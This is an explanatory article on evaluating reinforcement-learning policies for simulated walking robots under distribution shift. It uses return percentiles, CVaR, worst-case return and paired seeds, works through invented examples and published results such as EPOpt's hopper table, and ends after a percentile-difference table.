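# Do out-of-distribution gains in reinforcement learning cost the worst episodes? How return percentiles answer the question

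## Episode returns, distribution shift and what a mean hides

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. Researchers often study it on simulated robots, which can fall repeatedly without breaking. An experimenter can also double a simulated robot's weight or make the floor slippery by editing one number, so researchers often use these robots to test how well a learned behaviour holds up when conditions differ from those in training. They usually report the average score over many runs, but that average can rise even when the worst runs get worse.

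### A walking robot and its score

A good example is the two-legged robot in the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* documentation, part of Gymnasium, a widely used library of simulated tasks. The robot has seven body parts and moves only in a vertical plane. At every time step the program receives 17 numbers (torso height, joint angles, velocities) and sets six torques, one per hinge. The policy is the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does, here 17 numbers to six. An episode is one run of the task, from reset to a fall or to the limit of 1000 steps, which is eight seconds of simulated time. Each step yields a reward $r_t$, and the sum over an episode of $T$ steps is the episode return:

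$$R=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t$$

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give later rewards less weight during training but score finished policies by the plain sum of rewards. From here on, "return" means that sum. The simulator adds a little random noise to every starting position and velocity, so even a fixed policy with no randomness of its own produces a distribution of returns.

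At each step, the walker's reward is 1 for staying up, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a penalty of 0.001 times the sum of the squared torques. Each torque lies between −1 and 1, so the penalty never exceeds 0.006 per step and hardly matters. A walker that moves at two metres per second earns about 3 per step, or 3000 over a full episode, while one that stands still earns about 1000 per episode. The episode ends as soon as the torso drops below 0.8 metres, rises above 2 metres, or tilts by more than one radian (about 57 degrees).

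The hopper is similar, with one leg, four body parts and three torques. Its reward has the same form, but Farama Foundation's *Hopper* has a stricter posture limit and ends the episode at a tilt of 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. The half-cheetah is a flat, two-legged runner. Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* rewards forward speed minus a much heavier effort penalty, gives no bonus for staying up, and never ends an episode early, even if the runner is on its back with 900 steps left.

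Environments with the same name can have different rewards and termination rules. In *EPOpt*, a method for training one policy on many variants of a simulated robot, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) added a bonus for staying up and a termination rule to their half-cheetah. The walker in the DeepMind Control Suite, another common library, has an entirely different reward, whose code *Intrinsically Motivated Self-supervised Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reproduces. Each step earns between 0 and 1, the product of a posture score and a speed score, so an upright walker that makes no headway gets a sixth of the maximum. Returns from the two walkers are therefore on different scales, and a fall affects them differently.

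### Changing the conditions

A distribution shift is a difference between training and test conditions, such as making the walker's torso heavier after training. Zhao (2026), in *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, did this to a simulated walker, multiplying its torso mass by three and by five. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, list five things that can change: the starting states, how the agent observes the world, how its actions are carried out, the dynamics, and the reward. A heavier torso changes the dynamics, so good results with one are not evidence that the agent can handle a faulty camera, which changes how it observes the world. Wibowo and colleagues argue that a claim of robustness should name the changes that were tested.

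A test condition is in-distribution for a policy if the policy's training conditions cover it, and out-of-distribution if they don't, so the same condition can be in-distribution for one policy and out-of-distribution for another. In one of the *EPOpt* experiments, three hopper policies each trained on a single torso mass (3, 6 or 9), and a fourth trained on masses drawn at random around 6. A torso mass of 8 is out-of-distribution for the policy trained only on 6, but in-distribution for the fourth. The single-mass policies became unstable at even slightly different masses and the hopper fell over, while the fourth policy kept it upright across the whole range. An environment instance is one fixed setting of the physical parameters, such as one torso mass with one friction value.

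A mean return can mislead when it is taken over changing conditions. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) describes three hypothetical agents in an environment that drifts further from training with every episode. All three average a return of 10, but one holds steady while another starts highest, ends lowest and would be a poor choice for a long deployment. A mean can also mislead under a single fixed shift, and in locomotion the reason is how falls affect the return.

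### Why returns split into falls and walks

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), which describes experiments on simulated two- and four-legged robots, says that the constant bonus for staying up encourages longer episodes. Without it, the effort penalties might produce a policy that ends each episode as fast as it can. In *DeepMimic* (2018), a paper on simulated characters that imitate recorded movements, termination penalizes a fall by leaving the character with zero reward for the rest of the episode.

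Together these rules make the return largely a measure of how long the robot stayed upright. A walker that earns 3 per step finishes with 300 if it falls at step 100 and 3000 if it completes the episode. Speed affects the return among completed walks, but no plausible difference in speed matters as much as an early fall. For the hopper, Rajeswaran and colleagues say that a return above 2500 roughly means it moved forward for the whole episode without falling.

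The timing of the falls determines how cleanly the returns split into two groups. If most falls happen in the first second or two, as one would expect when a heavier torso upsets the gait from the start, few returns lie between the low and high groups. If the robot is about equally likely to fall at any moment, late falls produce intermediate returns.

In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) took trained policies that were prone to bad outcomes, made several versions of each by applying one further training update with different data, and paired a version that succeeded with one that failed. In nearly all pairs, the two collected reward at almost exactly the same rate until the failing one made a sudden misstep. This ended the walker's episode. The half-cheetah, whose episodes cannot end early, got stuck in a posture that earned almost no reward,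 though it sometimes recovered. Low returns can therefore occur without a termination rule, but the robot has a chance to recover. These comparisons are between slightly different policies rather than repeat episodes of one policy, but a gait probably fails in much the same way in both cases.

The same experiments produced some return distributions whose mean did not match the returns of most updated policies, and Rahn and colleagues measured the tails from the most common return instead of the mean. Across 600 policies for a simulated four-legged robot, they also found that policies with similar mean returns could have very different tails.

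A mean can also hide differences between training runs, where each run trains a separate policy from its own random seed. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a mean return of about −425 for a group of agents, most of which score around −450, while some score −250. A reader who sees only the mean would picture an agent slightly better than the typical one and much worse than the good ones. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) discusses a similar two-peaked distribution and suggests percentile statistics as an alternative.

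### Four ways to summarise ten episodes

The returns below are invented. A baseline policy and two new methods each control a walker for ten episodes. Its torso is heavier than in training, with double the mass in five episodes and triple in the other five. Ten episodes are far too few to estimate the tail (the worst few per cent of episodes), but they make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Invented returns | Double torso mass | Triple torso mass |
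|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 500, 3000, 3100, 3200, 3300 | 300, 400, 2800, 2900, 3000 |
| Method A | 2200, 3000, 3100, 3200, 3300 | 1900, 2100, 2800, 2900, 3000 |
| Method B | 300, 3800, 3900, 4000, 4100 | 100, 200, 3600, 3700, 3800 |

The baseline falls in three episodes and completes the walk in the other seven. Its mean return is 2250, and no episode has a return within 500 points of that. Method A turns the three falls into slow but complete walks and leaves the other seven episodes unchanged. Method B makes the seven complete walks faster but falls sooner in the other three. Both methods have a mean return of 2750, a gain of 500 over the baseline.

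To define a return percentile, sort the $n$ returns from lowest to highest, $R_{(1)}\le\dots\le R_{(n)}$. The percentile $P_p$ is then the return at the position that cuts off the lowest $p$ per cent:

$$P_p=R_{(k)},\qquad k=\lceil pn/100\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With ten episodes P10 is the lowest return and P50 the fifth lowest, so the baseline has a P10 of 300 and a P50 of 2900. (Software often interpolates between neighbouring returns, which gives slightly different values in small samples.)

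A percentile marks an edge and is blind to how bad things get beyond it. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, averages everything beyond the edge. For the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, with $m=\alpha n$ a whole number,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}R_{(i)}$$

For the worst 20% of the baseline's episodes, this is the average of 300 and 400, or 350. Tetteh and Fleming apply the same idea to safety costs, a separate count of undesirable behaviour. Higher costs are worse, so they average the highest ones. They give the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost of 10 is well within a budget of 25, but its CVaR for the worst 10% is 100.

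Worst-case return sounds like the lowest number in the table, but it is something else. Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method*, train a policy to do as well as possible in whichever environment instance suits it least. The quantity at stake is the lowest expected return over a set $\Omega$ of instances:

$$R_{\text{worst}}=\min_{\omega\in\Omega}\ \mathbb{E}[R\mid\omega]$$

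Here $\omega$ is one instance, and the average is over episodes within it. The baseline's average return is 2620 at double mass and 1880 at triple mass, so its worst-case return, estimated from these episodes, is 1880.

| Invented example | Mean | P10 | P50 | CVaR, worst 20% | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2250 | 300 | 2900 | 350 | 1880 |
| Method A | 2750 | 1900 | 2900 | 2000 | 2540 |
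| Method B | 2750 | 100 | 3700 | 150 | 2280 |

P10 and CVaR distinguish the two methods. Method A raises P10 by 1600 and leaves P50 unchanged, while Method B lowers P10 by 200 and raises P50 by 800. Surprisingly, Method B also improves the worst-case return (last column) by 400 points, even though every one of its falls got worse. Worst-case return is itself a mean within each instance, so faster walks can outweigh earlier falls, as they do in the overall mean. Rajeswaran and colleagues use P10 as a proxy for worst-case return. That is often reasonable, but the two can move in opposite directions, so a claim about "the worst case" is hard to assess without knowing which one it refers to.

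### What "at the cost of" can mean

People who say that a method gains out-of-distribution performance "at a cost" may mean different losses, and each loss needs its own comparison.

Compared with the baseline, a new method can raise the mean return under shift while making the tail worse. In the invented example, this happens with Method B but not with Method A. A higher mean doesn't show whether the tail got worse, so the comparison also needs return percentiles, measured under the same shifted conditions as the mean.

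A policy could also get better under shift but worse in the conditions it trained on. Zhao tried several remedies for the walker with a heavier torso, including direct fine-tuning of the original controller, and found that they either failed to improve control or hurt in-distribution performance. Every episode in the invented table has a heavy torso, so testing for this problem would require a second set of episodes at normal mass, and a method could pass either test while failing the other.

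Conversely, a method that improves the worst episodes may lower the mean. The proper comparison is with a policy trained for the best average return on the same range of conditions, usually by domain randomization, which means training on environment instances drawn at random from that range. Rajeswaran and colleagues saw a small decrease in the hopper's average when they trained harder on its worst episodes. *RRLS* (2024), a benchmark suite for robust reinforcement learning, reports that M2TD3, the method of Tanabe and colleagues, still beats the standard algorithm TD3 on average score. That is encouraging, but TD3, as Tanabe and colleagues describe it, trains on one fixed setting of the physics, so its average over a range of settings is not hard to match.

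## Designing the test: which episodes to pool and compare

P10 depends on which episodes are pooled. Testing a policy ten times at one torso mass gives a different P10 from testing it over a range of masses. Anyone comparing two methods therefore has to decide which differences between episodes should count towards the tail, and test both methods under those same differences.

### Where the spread comes from

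Returns vary for four reasons. The starting state differs slightly between episodes. The environment instance may also differ, for example when the test covers several torso masses. There can also be randomness within an episode, because some policies choose their actions partly at random and some simulators add random forces or sensor noise at every step. Finally, the policy itself differs between training runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* attributes this last difference to the neural network's random starting weights and the particular stream of data each agent sees while learning.

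An experimenter can let one source of variation change and hold the others constant. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) computed one CVaR over repeated episodes of a single trained policy and another over the final performance of many training runs. They ranked several standard algorithms on these and other measures of reliability, and those with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.

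### Three P10s for one method

Suppose a method has produced ten policies from ten training runs. The policy from run 1 controls a walker for ten episodes at double torso mass and ten at triple, with a slightly different starting state each time.

| Run 1 | Invented returns |
|---|---|
| Double torso mass | 2400, 2900, 2950, 3000, 3000, 3050, 3050, 3100, 3100, 3150 |
| Triple torso mass | 200, 300, 400, 2600, 2700, 2700, 2800, 2800, 2900, 2900 |

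The mean of these twenty returns is 2500. The other nine policies go through the same test and have mean returns of 1200, 2400, 2450, 2500, 2550, 2550, 2600, 2600 and 2650.

| What goes into the P10 | P10 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1, double mass, ten starting states | 2400 | How badly does this policy do from an unlucky start when the load is double? |
| Run 1, triple mass, ten starting states | 200 | The same, when the load is triple |
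| Run 1, both masses pooled | 300 | How badly does this policy do when either load is equally likely? |
| Mean returns of the ten runs | 1200 | How good is the policy from an unlucky training run? |

All of these are correct, and a method can improve one without changing another. If a more dependable training procedure raises the worst run's mean from 1200 to 2500, the P10 over training runs rises from 1200 to 2400, but the policy from run 1 still falls in three of its ten episodes at triple mass.

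The pooled P10 also depends on the grid, meaning the set of environment instances in the test. If we add two milder instances to the example, with ten completed walks in each and every return above 2400, the pool grows to 40 episodes. P10 is then the fourth lowest return instead of the second, and it rises from 300 to 2400 even though the policy hasn't changed. The experimenter should therefore fix the grid and the number of episodes per instance before seeing any results. Reporting P10 for each instance next to the pooled figure also helps readers see where the low returns come from.

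Rajeswaran and colleagues tested hopper policies on a grid of physical parameters and reported return percentiles from the 5th to the 90th. Their 10th percentile (P10) pools episodes from across the grid, so it depends on how many difficult hoppers the grid contains as well as how often the policy stumbles.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) also plots percentile curves, but its percentiles are over policies rather than episodes. The method trains a policy against an adversary, a second policy that learns to disrupt the robot's movement by applying forces to it. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random seeds, sorted them by final reward, and plotted the result as percentiles. A low percentile therefore represents an unlucky training run, including in a second set of curves for which a learned adversary disturbs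 the robot during the test.

The percentiles in these curves are over training runs, not episodes. The CVaR that Pinto and colleagues use to motivate their method isn't over episodes either, because it averages the expected returns in the worst environment instances. The curves were also measured without a change of physics. When they change the torso mass and the friction at test time, they report average rewards and no percentiles, with standard deviations only in the mass test. The curves do suit their purpose, which was to show that training had become more dependable. Pinto and colleagues note that on difficult tasks such as the walker only a small fraction of training runs produce a stable gait, so a method that raises that fraction is useful. But the curves are not evidence that adversarial training improves the worst episodes of a given policy under shift.

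### Which parameters to shift, and how far

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a library of robust reinforcement-learning algorithms with a shared set of tests. The tests multiply the gravity, body shape or motor strength of the hopper, walker and half-cheetah by factors from 0.6 to 1.4, changing one parameter at a time. The settings are grouped into four levels by distance from normal, from the mildest (0.9 and 1.1) to the harshest (0.6 and 1.4).

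Each level thus combines a decrease with an increase, and the two may be quite different problems for the robot. For example, weak motors may make a walker fall, while strong ones only make it overshoot. Nearly all the low returns in that level would then come from the decrease, which is another reason to look at the instances separately.

Changing one parameter at a time shows which change hurt performance, but it leaves out combinations. A heavy torso on a slippery floor could be much worse than either alone. Pinto and colleagues varied mass and friction together for this reason. Chen and colleagues have a smaller test with several simultaneous shifts, where two strong methods did worse than under any one of those shifts alone.

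The best guide to how far the test conditions should range is a measurement from the real system, if there is one. For a two-armed robot, Chen and colleagues took the execution delay (83 milliseconds) and the noise in the motor commands (0.020 radians) from hardware logs. Both values are the second of their four levels, so the test includes conditions milder and harsher than the real ones. Without such a measurement, a short pilot test can at least rule out ranges where no policy ever falls or every policy always does, since the tail then reveals little about the difference between two methods.

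The experimenter also has to choose when the parameter changes. It can stay fixed for a whole batch of episodes, take a new random value at each reset, or drift during an episode. Chen and colleagues record this choice in every test configuration. If torso mass changes at each reset and nobody logs it, the return percentiles mix the spread over instances with the spread over starting states, and no later analysis can separate the two.

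### Which policies have practised on the shifted values

The next step is to check whether any of the compared policies trained on the test values. *RobustRLlib* tests SAC, a standard training algorithm, with and without domain randomization. Plain SAC trains only on the normal values of gravity, body shape and motor strength, while the randomized version draws them at random from between 0.9 and 1.1 times normal. The mildest test level, 0.9 and 1.1, is therefore out-of-distribution for the plain policy but in-distribution for the randomized one, at the edge of its range. From 0.8 and 1.2 outwards, the shift is out-of-distribution for both.

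Such a comparison is fair, since domain randomization is meant to give a policy practice on varied physics. But a better tail at the mildest level shows only that this practice helps. The outer levels are needed to show whether the benefit extends to conditions that neither policy has seen, and a percentile pooled over all four levels doesn't separate the two effects.

Chen and colleagues tested a simulated humanoid robot under 31 conditions, which they classify by the range that the randomized policies trained on. Six conditions lie inside that range, eighteen on its boundary and five beyond it, and the other two use the normal settings. For friction, the training range is 0.2 to 1.1, and the test beyond it uses 0.1. The six inside conditions are not inside the training range of every policy, because two of the five methods trained only on the normal settings.

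The comparison for the walker with a heavier torso is more uneven. Zhao trained a correction to the controller in the shifted environment, while the baseline was never trained with a heavy torso. The result can show that adapting to a known shift works, but not that the adapted controller would handle a new one.

### Seeds that both methods share

In a paired evaluation, both policies face the same environment instance and the same starting state, episode by episode, so that neither has easier conditions. Pairing can also make the comparison more precise. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, works out by how much for a difference between two means. Let $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ be the returns of the new method and the baseline on the same seed, and let $n$ be the number of seeds. Then

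$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta_{\text{pair}})=\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta_{\text{ind}})-\frac{2}{n}\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1,Y_0)$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is the estimated difference, with shared seeds on the left and independent seeds on the right. If seeds that are bad for one method tend to be bad for the other, the covariance is positive and pairing reduces the error. If the returns are unrelated, pairing changes nothing, and if they are negatively related it makes the estimate worse.

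Sharma tested pairing in an economic simulator, where the correlations between paired outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, pairing made the confidence interval for output per head about ten times narrower with the same 44 simulator runs. Pairing may not work as well for walking robots. Sharma's seeds governed the training as well as the test, whereas an evaluation seed for two finished policies controls only the test conditions. Across a grid of torso masses, the correlation is probably positive, because tripling the mass makes walking harder for both policies. At a single mass it could be close to zero, since two policies with different gaits may stumble from different starting states. For P10, pairing helps if the same episodes tend to land in the worst tenth for both policies. The paired returns are enough to check all of this.

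Two methods run with the same seed number can still face different conditions. If the policy and simulator draw their random numbers from one shared sequence, a policy that picks its actions at random uses up some of the numbers. The simulator then receives different ones, and the two robots no longer experience the same pushes. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends seeding every source of variation and reusing each seed for both methods, and *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* advises separate seeds for the agent and the environment.

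If one seed covers a batch of twenty episodes and the simulator draws random numbers at every step, a policy that falls early uses fewer of them, so its next episode starts from a different state than the other policy's. Setting a new, recorded seed before every episode avoids this.

A simple way to test whether the pairing works is to run the same policy twice on the same seed and instance. If the two returns differ, some randomness is still outside the experimenter's control. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that an agent with a fixed seed in a deterministic simulator repeats its behaviour exactly, so experimenters can run the same agent with and without a shift. They also warn that exact repetition can be hard to achieve on graphics processors.

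### Which training runs to include

A thousand episodes of one policy can show how that policy performs, but not how the next training run will turn out. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) describes ten training runs of the same algorithm with identical settings, split into two groups of five. The average learning curves of the two groups can look as if they came from different algorithms. If a new method and a baseline are compared using one run of each, the difference between them could easily be due to the random seeds.

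The same paper mentions that some researchers report the average of only their best runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* notes that researchers commonly exclude rats that perform poorly from animal experiments, because biologists have identified genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Nobody has comparable grounds for excluding a badly trained policy, and readers of a study of the tail want to know about the bad runs too.

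Selection can still be legitimate if it is part of the method. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some policies for inserting a peg learned to drop the peg above the hole and grasp it again, which worked in simulation but needed precise timing and was prone to fail on a real robot. The researchers therefore trained several policies, measured how often each succeeded with noise added to its actions, and chose the best. They found that this success rate correlated well with real-world performance. If the same selection would be done before deployment, the test can evaluate only the selected policy, as long as the baseline gets the same number of attempts and the same selection. The selection should use different episodes from the final test, because the winner's score on the selection episodes is partly luck.

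If every run counts, the clearest report gives the P10 over each run's episodes and shows how it varies across runs. Pooling the episodes of all runs instead measures how bad an episode can be when both the policy and the conditions are chosen at random.

### Which checkpoint to test

A single training run produces many policies, because every update changes the network. Experimenters save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, and usually test the last one. Rahn and colleagues, whose single-update comparisons came up earlier, measured how much the choice of checkpoint can matter. They tried 1000 different updates on each of 600 checkpoints from three standard algorithms (20 runs per algorithm, ten checkpoints per run).

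The policies, the simulator and the starting state had no randomness, so any spread in the returns came from the update alone. For many checkpoints, up to roughly 10% of the updates led to a return less than half the most common one. Two hopper policies had similar returns, but one moved with a curved gait that was sometimes faster and often failed after an update. The other hopped upright and could be slower, but was very stable. Rahn and colleagues conclude that one shouldn't simply deploy the final policy from training.

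These percentiles are over updated policies, each run only once, rather than over episodes. But if one update can determine whether a robot falls from a standard start, it can surely change that robot's P10. A fair comparison therefore needs to set a rule for choosing the checkpoint in advance and use it for both methods. Testing the last five or ten checkpoints of each run is better, because it shows whether a difference in P10 persists after a few more updates.

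Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) found in *Moments Matter* that the training method can influence this sensitivity. They started from PPO, a standard algorithm in which a second network, the critic, predicts the return. Their critic instead predicts a distribution of returns, and a penalty steers the policy away from situations where that distribution has heavy tails. For the two-legged walker, the standard deviation of the returns after one further update, averaged over ten training seeds, fell from 799 with plain PPO to 196 with their method. The reduction depended on the penalty, since the standard deviation rose to 1246 with the new critic alone.

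For the half-cheetah, the same penalty raised the standard deviation from 265 to 413. Jabs and colleagues suggest that the method helps where the ordinary critic's predictions match the actual returns poorly, and in the half-cheetah they already matched fairly well. Standard deviation also counts unusually good returns as spread. None of these robots was tested with a heavier torso or on a slippery floor. The 75% result is about checkpoints and doesn't show whether the walker's worst episodes would improve under shift.

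### What averaging within a run removes

A carefully designed test can still hide the worst episodes if the final report averages returns across episodes. Chen and colleagues train each method from five seeds, freeze the last checkpoint (except for one method designed to keep its best checkpoint) and run 20 paired episodes per test condition. They then average the 20 returns for each training seed and calculate their scores and confidence intervals from those averages.

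After averaging, two policies with the same average return look identical, even if only one of them ever falls. Chen and colleagues report the spread across the five seeds, which measures how much the training runs differ. A method could have a small spread even if all its policies sometimes fall, as long as they fall about equally often.

The benchmark also rescales returns to make tasks comparable. It uses the same two reference values for every method on a task, so the returns stay in the same order and the same episodes fall at each percentile. The averaging, however, removes the episode tail. For its more advanced robots, the benchmark keeps some information about the tail by reporting the share of humanoid episodes that last the full 20 seconds without a fall and the share of drawer-opening episodes that stay within a safety budget. These shares show how often episodes fail, but not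 how badly.

Chen and colleagues chose this protocol to compare average robustness across many methods, and it is reasonable for that purpose. Getting percentiles as well would only require saving each episode's return, since each trained policy already runs 480 episodes across the 24 shifted conditions of the main hopper test.

### What to save

One row per episode is enough for every comparison described here.

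| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Policy | Method, training run and checkpoint |
| Environment instance | The actual value of every shifted parameter, such as torso mass and friction |
| Seed | The evaluation seeds for this episode, separately for simulator and policy |
| Return | The plain sum of rewards, before any averaging or rescaling |
| Length | Number of time steps |
| Reason for ending | Fall (and which limit the robot crossed), time limit or simulator error |

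Without the last two fields, the return can be ambiguous. A walker with a return of 1500 may have shuffled along for all 1000 steps at 1.5 per step, or walked briskly at 3 per step and fallen after 500 steps.

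## Computing and reading the differences between return percentiles

Comparing two methods percentile by percentile takes only a few lines of code once every episode's return is on file. Sort each method's returns separately, find the same percentile in both lists, and subtract the baseline's value from the new method's:

$$\Delta_p=P_p^{\text{new}}-P_p^{\text{base}}$$

Economists call this percentile difference a quantile treatment effect. *Semiparametric Estimation of Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Athey, Bickel and colleagues, 2021) estimates it the same way, from the sorted outcomes of a treated group and a control group. If both reinforcement learning methods ran the same number of episodes, one can subtract the sorted lists line by line. The table does this for the ten invented walker episodes from earlier, in which Method A prevented the baseline's three falls and Method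 B made the walker move faster but fall sooner.

| Percentile | Baseline | Method A | Method B | A minus baseline | B minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P10 | 300 | 1900 | 100 | +1600 | −200 |
| P20 | 400 | 2100 | 200 | +1700 | −200 |
| P30 | 500 | 2200 | 300 | +1700 | −200 |
| P40 | 2800 | 2800 | 3600 | 0 | +800 |
| P50 | 2900 | 2900 | 3700 | 0 | +800 |
| P60 | 3000 | 3000 | 3800 | 0 | +800 |
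| P70 | 3000 | 3000 | 3800 | 0 | +800 |
| P80 | 3100 | 3100 | 3900 | 0 | +800 |
| P90 | 3200 | 3200 | 4000 | 0 | +800 |
| P100 | 3300 | 3300 | 4100 | 0 | +800 |

When each method has several training runs, the differences can be computed as psychologists do when they have many trials from each of several people. *The relationship between self, value-based reward, and emotion prioritisation effects* describes how to compute the percentiles for each participant under each condition, subtract them within the participant, and test whether the differences at each percentile are consistently above or below zero. Training runs can take the place of participants, but a participant experiences both conditions, while run 3 of the new method usually has nothing to do with run 3 of the baseline. When runs are not paired, it makes more sense to average P10 over the runs of each method and subtract the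 averages.

### Checking the differences against the mean

In the table above, each of the last two columns averages 500, which is exactly the gain in mean return. This always works, because sorting a list doesn't change its average. With all percentiles instead of ten, the average becomes an integral. Writing $u$ for the percentile as a fraction, so that $u=0.1$ is P10,

$$\bar R^{\text{new}}-\bar R^{\text{base}}=\int_0^1\Delta(u)\,du$$

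Athey and colleagues describe the average effect as one member of a family of weighted averages of percentile differences. The mean gain gives every percentile equal weight, and the gain in the median puts all the weight on P50. The gain in CVaR puts equal weight on the worst fraction $\alpha$ and none on the rest:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha^{\text{new}}-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha^{\text{base}}=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha}\Delta(u)\,du$$

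For the worst 20% of episodes, the average of the top two rows of the table is +1650 for Method A and −200 for Method B.

The link to the mean also helps catch mistakes. If the differences computed from one's own data don't average out to the gain in the mean, there is a bug. Published tables usually list only a few percentiles, so the check is less exact. One way to do it is to join the listed differences with straight lines and compare the area under them with the gain in the mean. Another is to work out how much the episodes up to P90 can contribute to the mean at most, given that no return between two listed percentiles can exceed the upper one. The top tenth must supply the rest. If that would require an implausibly high average, the mean and the percentiles don't describe the same set of returns.

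### What the shape of the curve means

When the percentile difference is plotted against the percentile, a flat line above zero means that every percentile rose by the same amount, which could happen if the new policy walked slightly faster in every episode. Method A's curve is high on the left and zero elsewhere, so its whole gain is at the low percentiles. A curve that stays at zero and rises only on the right means that only the good episodes improved. Method B's curve crosses zero, with losses at the low percentiles and gains at the higher ones.

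A comparison of means can't tell these shapes apart. Rousselet (2020) demonstrates this with simulated data in a guide to the shift function, a plot of percentile differences common in psychology and neuroscience. In one simulation all nine differences, from P10 to P90, are around 0.6 in the same direction. In another the two groups are almost the same up to the median, and the gap then widens steadily. A standard test for a difference in means gives a clear positive result both times. (Rousselet subtracts the second group from the first, so a higher second group appears as a negative difference. It is worth checking the order of subtraction before reading any such plot.)

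The horizontal axis varies between fields. Rousselet puts one group's percentile values there, while *Risk factors for childhood obesity*, a study of children's body-mass index, uses the average of the two groups' values. With the average, if P10 is 21 in one group and 20 in the other, the point goes at 20.5 across and 1 up. When returns split into falls and completed walks, most points would bunch up at the two ends under either choice, so a plot with the percentile number on the horizontal axis is easier to read.

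With such returns, a change in how often the robot falls produces a tall, narrow block in the curve. Suppose a fall always earns 300 and a completed walk 3000, and a new method reduces the share of falls from 30% to 10%. The percentile difference is zero up to P10, 2700 from there to P30, and zero above. The height of the block is the gap between a fall and a walk, and its width is the change in the share of falls. The mean gain is the block's area, 20% of 2700, or 540. But the difference at P10 is zero, so someone who looked only at P10 would miss the drop in falls. It helps to also report the share of episodes below a fixed return.

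### When one method is better at every percentile

If no percentile difference is negative and at least one is positive, the choice is easy. The new method's returns then have what statisticians call first-order stochastic dominance over the baseline's. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines this in terms of $F(z)$, the probability that the return is no higher than $z$:

$$F_{\text{new}}(z)\le F_{\text{base}}(z)\quad\text{for every } z$$

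So whatever return we pick as the minimum acceptable, the new method is no more likely to miss it. Equivalently, according to the same source, the new method has at least as high an expected utility under every utility function that never decreases as the return rises. People who disagree about how much worse a fall is than a slow walk would still have no reason to prefer the baseline. Method A dominates the baseline in this sense, but Method B doesn't, so whether to use Method B depends on how bad a fall is.

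Many pairs of methods have curves that cross, so first-order dominance can't rank them. *Beyond Expectations* (2024), which applies stochastic dominance to policies by comparing their trajectory returns, also discusses a weaker version, second-order dominance. It requires one method's CVaR to be at least as high as the other's for every worst fraction $\alpha$, up to $\alpha=1$, where CVaR is the mean. A method can therefore do worse at high percentiles if larger gains at lower percentiles make up for it. Method B fails this test too, since its CVaR for the worst 20% is 200 below the baseline's.

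A few percentiles can't prove dominance, because there may be a loss between them or below the lowest. Rousselet compares two samples of 300 values from the same distribution and finds small differences, so a claim of dominance also needs confidence intervals.

### The hopper trained on its worst episodes

The *EPOpt* paper contains one of the few published percentile tables for a locomotion task. In each training iteration, its algorithm draws 240 hoppers that differ in torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and inertia, and runs the current policy for one episode on each. It then updates the policy using only the fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes with the lowest returns. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ the policy learns from the worst 24 episodes, and with $\varepsilon=1$ it learns from all 240, which is ordinary domain randomization.

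Rajeswaran and colleagues aim for a high CVaR, which they define as the average expected return on the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of hoppers. But the algorithm runs only one episode per hopper, so it can't distinguish a difficult hopper from an unlucky episode and selects a mixture of both. Small values of $\varepsilon$ also made learning unstable when used from the start. They suggest that punishing poor episodes so heavily might hold back the exploration needed to find good ones. They therefore trained with $\varepsilon=1$ for 100 iterations before switching to the chosen value for another 100.

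The table gives six of the nine rows that Rajeswaran and colleagues report for their test grid. "One hopper" is a policy trained with a standard algorithm on a single hopper with average parameters.

| Training | Mean | P5 | P10 | P25 | P50 | P75 | P90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hopper | 1710 | 352 | 414 | 646 | 1323 | 3088 | 3272 |
| ε = 1 | 3224 | 1198 | 1354 | 1928 | 3461 | 3557 | 3604 |
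| ε = 0.5 | 3122 | 984 | 1196 | 1969 | 3430 | 3481 | 3567 |
| ε = 0.3 | 3121 | 1461 | 1635 | 3251 | 3395 | 3477 | 3513 |
| ε = 0.1 | 3063 | 1618 | 2848 | 3223 | 3286 | 3336 | 3396 |
| ε = 0.05 | 2889 | 1662 | 2633 | 2841 | 2939 | 2966 | 3083 |

The policies for every value of $\varepsilon$ were trained on hoppers that varied in the same parameters as the test grid, so the grid is in-distribution for them. It is mostly out-of-distribution for the policy trained on a single hopper. Subtracting one row from another gives the percentile differences.

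| Change in training | Mean | P5 | P10 | P25 | P50 | P75 | P90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hopper → ε = 0.1 | +1353 | +1266 | +2434 | +2577 | +1963 | +248 | +124 |
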